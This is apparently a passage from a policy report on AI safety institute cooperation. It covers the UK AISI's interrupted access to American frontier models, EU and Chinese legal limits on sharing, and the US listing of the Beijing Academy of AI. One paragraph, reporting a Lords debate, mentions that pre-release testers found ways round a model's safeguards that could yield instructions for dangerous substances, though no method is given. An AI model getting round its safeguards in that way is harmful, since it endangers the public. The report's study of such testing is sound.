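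Britain also has less to offer in return than it did in 2024. CAISI has pre-release agreements with five leading developers, and the newer ones allow tests in classified environments (The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*). After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside its evaluators and a "significant" amount of computing power. It announced nothing comparable for Britain. American agencies can therefore test these developers' models without British help, although they may still value UK AISI's skill and a second opinion.

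Even a temporary loss of access matters. If open-weight models match a new hacking ability in four to seven months, as UK AISI estimates, a one-month delay in an institute's testing can leave British companies with between a seventh and a quarter less time to prepare.

One peer argued in the Lords that voluntary cooperation was no longer enough and that UK AISI should have the legal power to delay or prevent a model's launch in Britain. The peer said that the institute had found ways round Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister did not take up the proposal and defended the existing system, in which each sector's regulator deals with AI in its own field.

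The EU has gone further. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the AI Act gives the European AI Office published powers to demand information, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to do so. In contrast, the American threshold for early access is classified. RUSI also notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

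Legal powers would have helped Britain only up to a point. A British law could make testing a condition for selling a model in Britain, which would be effective against a company that wants British customers and is free to comply. But if two governments make conflicting demands, a company can obey both by leaving the smaller market. The law would not have given Britain access to Mythos 5.1, which the US government had forbidden Anthropic to share and which Anthropic was not offering in Britain.

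Another response is to build more technology at home. The minister told the Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in British AI, and an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI institute, proposed a state-backed model trained on British data. RUSI expects American restrictions to encourage such projects in many countries. A national model might keep hospitals and ministries running during another suspension. But it would not replace UK AISI's agreements, because British testers would still need access to American models to learn what those models can do.

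### The listing of the Beijing Academy of AI

UK AISI had to wait for certain models, but the Beijing Academy of AI is itself under a restriction that has no end date. The US Commerce Department added the academy to its Entity List in March 2025, along with dozens of other organisations, most of them Chinese. The department said it was targeting organisations that develop advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for customers with close ties to China's military industry.

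Because the academy is on the Entity List, anyone who wants to send it goods, software or technology covered by American export rules must first apply for a licence from the Commerce Department, which normally refuses. The rules also apply to American products abroad, so a British institute may need an American licence to send it American hardware or unpublished American software.

The restrictions do not generally cover published material. An American scientist can send the academy a published paper, discuss it at a conference and recommend a public benchmark. The list restricts only what Americans send, so the academy can still give them its own tests and results.

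Export rules could hinder the exchange of code and logs that makes joint testing useful. If an American tester exchanged these with the academy, as the institutes did with one another in the Network's 2024 pilot, each unpublished script might count as an export of technology. The two sides could avoid the problem by publishing everything before they discuss it, which is practical for tests of school mathematics but not for tests of hacking or biological weapons.

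The listing's effect on the academy's role in safety talks is harder to establish. The academy co-hosted the scientists' dialogue in Beijing in March 2024, a year before it was listed. When the dialogue returned to China in July 2025, the co-host was the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The organisers may have wanted to spare American participants legal trouble, or they may have preferred Qi Zhi, which is led by Andrew Yao, one of the dialogues' convenors. The academy remained one of CnAISDA's eight members, so an American body that works with the whole coalition has to make sure that controlled technology does not reach the academy.

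The list also includes Chinese AI research bodies other than the academy. The United States added the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in 2022. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which later worked with Concordia AI on managing the risks of open-weight models. Americans therefore face legal difficulties in working with some of the Chinese organisations most willing to work on frontier safety. Additions usually take effect without notice, so a project can become unlawful halfway through.

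### Chinese limits on disclosure

Chinese law restricts exchanges in the other direction. Under the Data Security Law of 2021 and its accompanying rules, an organisation needs a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad, and officials have wide discretion over what counts as important. In 2023 China also widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data that concern national security, even if they are not formally state secrets. A Chinese tester therefore has good reason to ask for permission before showing foreigners the full record of a dangerous test.

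China's rules on software flaws affect cyber tests most directly. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid anyone to share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. If a Chinese institute found that a new model could break into a widely used American router, it could warn the manufacturer but could not give the details to CAISI or UK AISI until they were public. This may be part of why Z.ai now plans to publish its model's findings through state databases.

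Together, the American and Chinese restrictions leave little that the two countries' institutes can share freely. An American tester cannot freely send unpublished methods to a listed Chinese institute, and a Chinese tester cannot freely report unpublished flaws to an American one. They should still be able to share published benchmarks, scores for released models and general descriptions of an incident. Anything more would need approval from officials outside the institutes.

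### Which conditions failed

Most of these failures concern two of the six conditions for a useful partner, access to models and political continuity.

| Case | Condition that failed | Did cooperation recover? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 suspension | Access to models; political continuity on the American side | Yes, UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 again by late July |
| Mythos 5.1 withheld | Access to models | Unconfirmed for this model |
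| Reported White House request | Access to models; political continuity on the American side | Reportedly, within about three weeks |
| Listing of the Beijing Academy of AI | Ability to keep technology from its own military, in Washington's judgement | No sign of it |
| Chinese limits on disclosure | None of the six | The limits are permanent |

The Chinese rules do not fit any of the six conditions, because an institute can be competent, discreet and well connected and still lack permission to share what it knows. The American listing would likewise bind CAISI's staff, however much they trusted their Chinese colleagues.

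The evidence that allies recover from such disputes and rivals do not is thin. The two British disputes involved the same institute, the same American administration and the same main developer, so they are closer to one case than two. Even if they were independent and cooperation had fully recovered after both, two recoveries out of two would be compatible with a true recovery rate as low as about 16%, at the 95% confidence level. The academy is a single case, and the Commerce Department listed it for alleged military ties, not for anything it did in safety talks.

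The choice of cases is also lopsided, since all the interruptions came from Washington. This is partly because American developers have most of the models worth withholding and partly because the press reports American decisions. If the Chinese government told one of its institutes to turn down a British invitation, outsiders might never hear of it. Quiet withdrawals like the American absence from the Network's third joint exercise, which nobody has publicly explained, are also easy to miss.

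The next restricted American model will be a better test of the British arrangement than October's press reports. UK AISI and CAISI could make that test useful by publishing the date each received the model. The dates would reveal no secrets about the model and would show whether British testers now get access before release, after a fixed wait or only when a minister asks.
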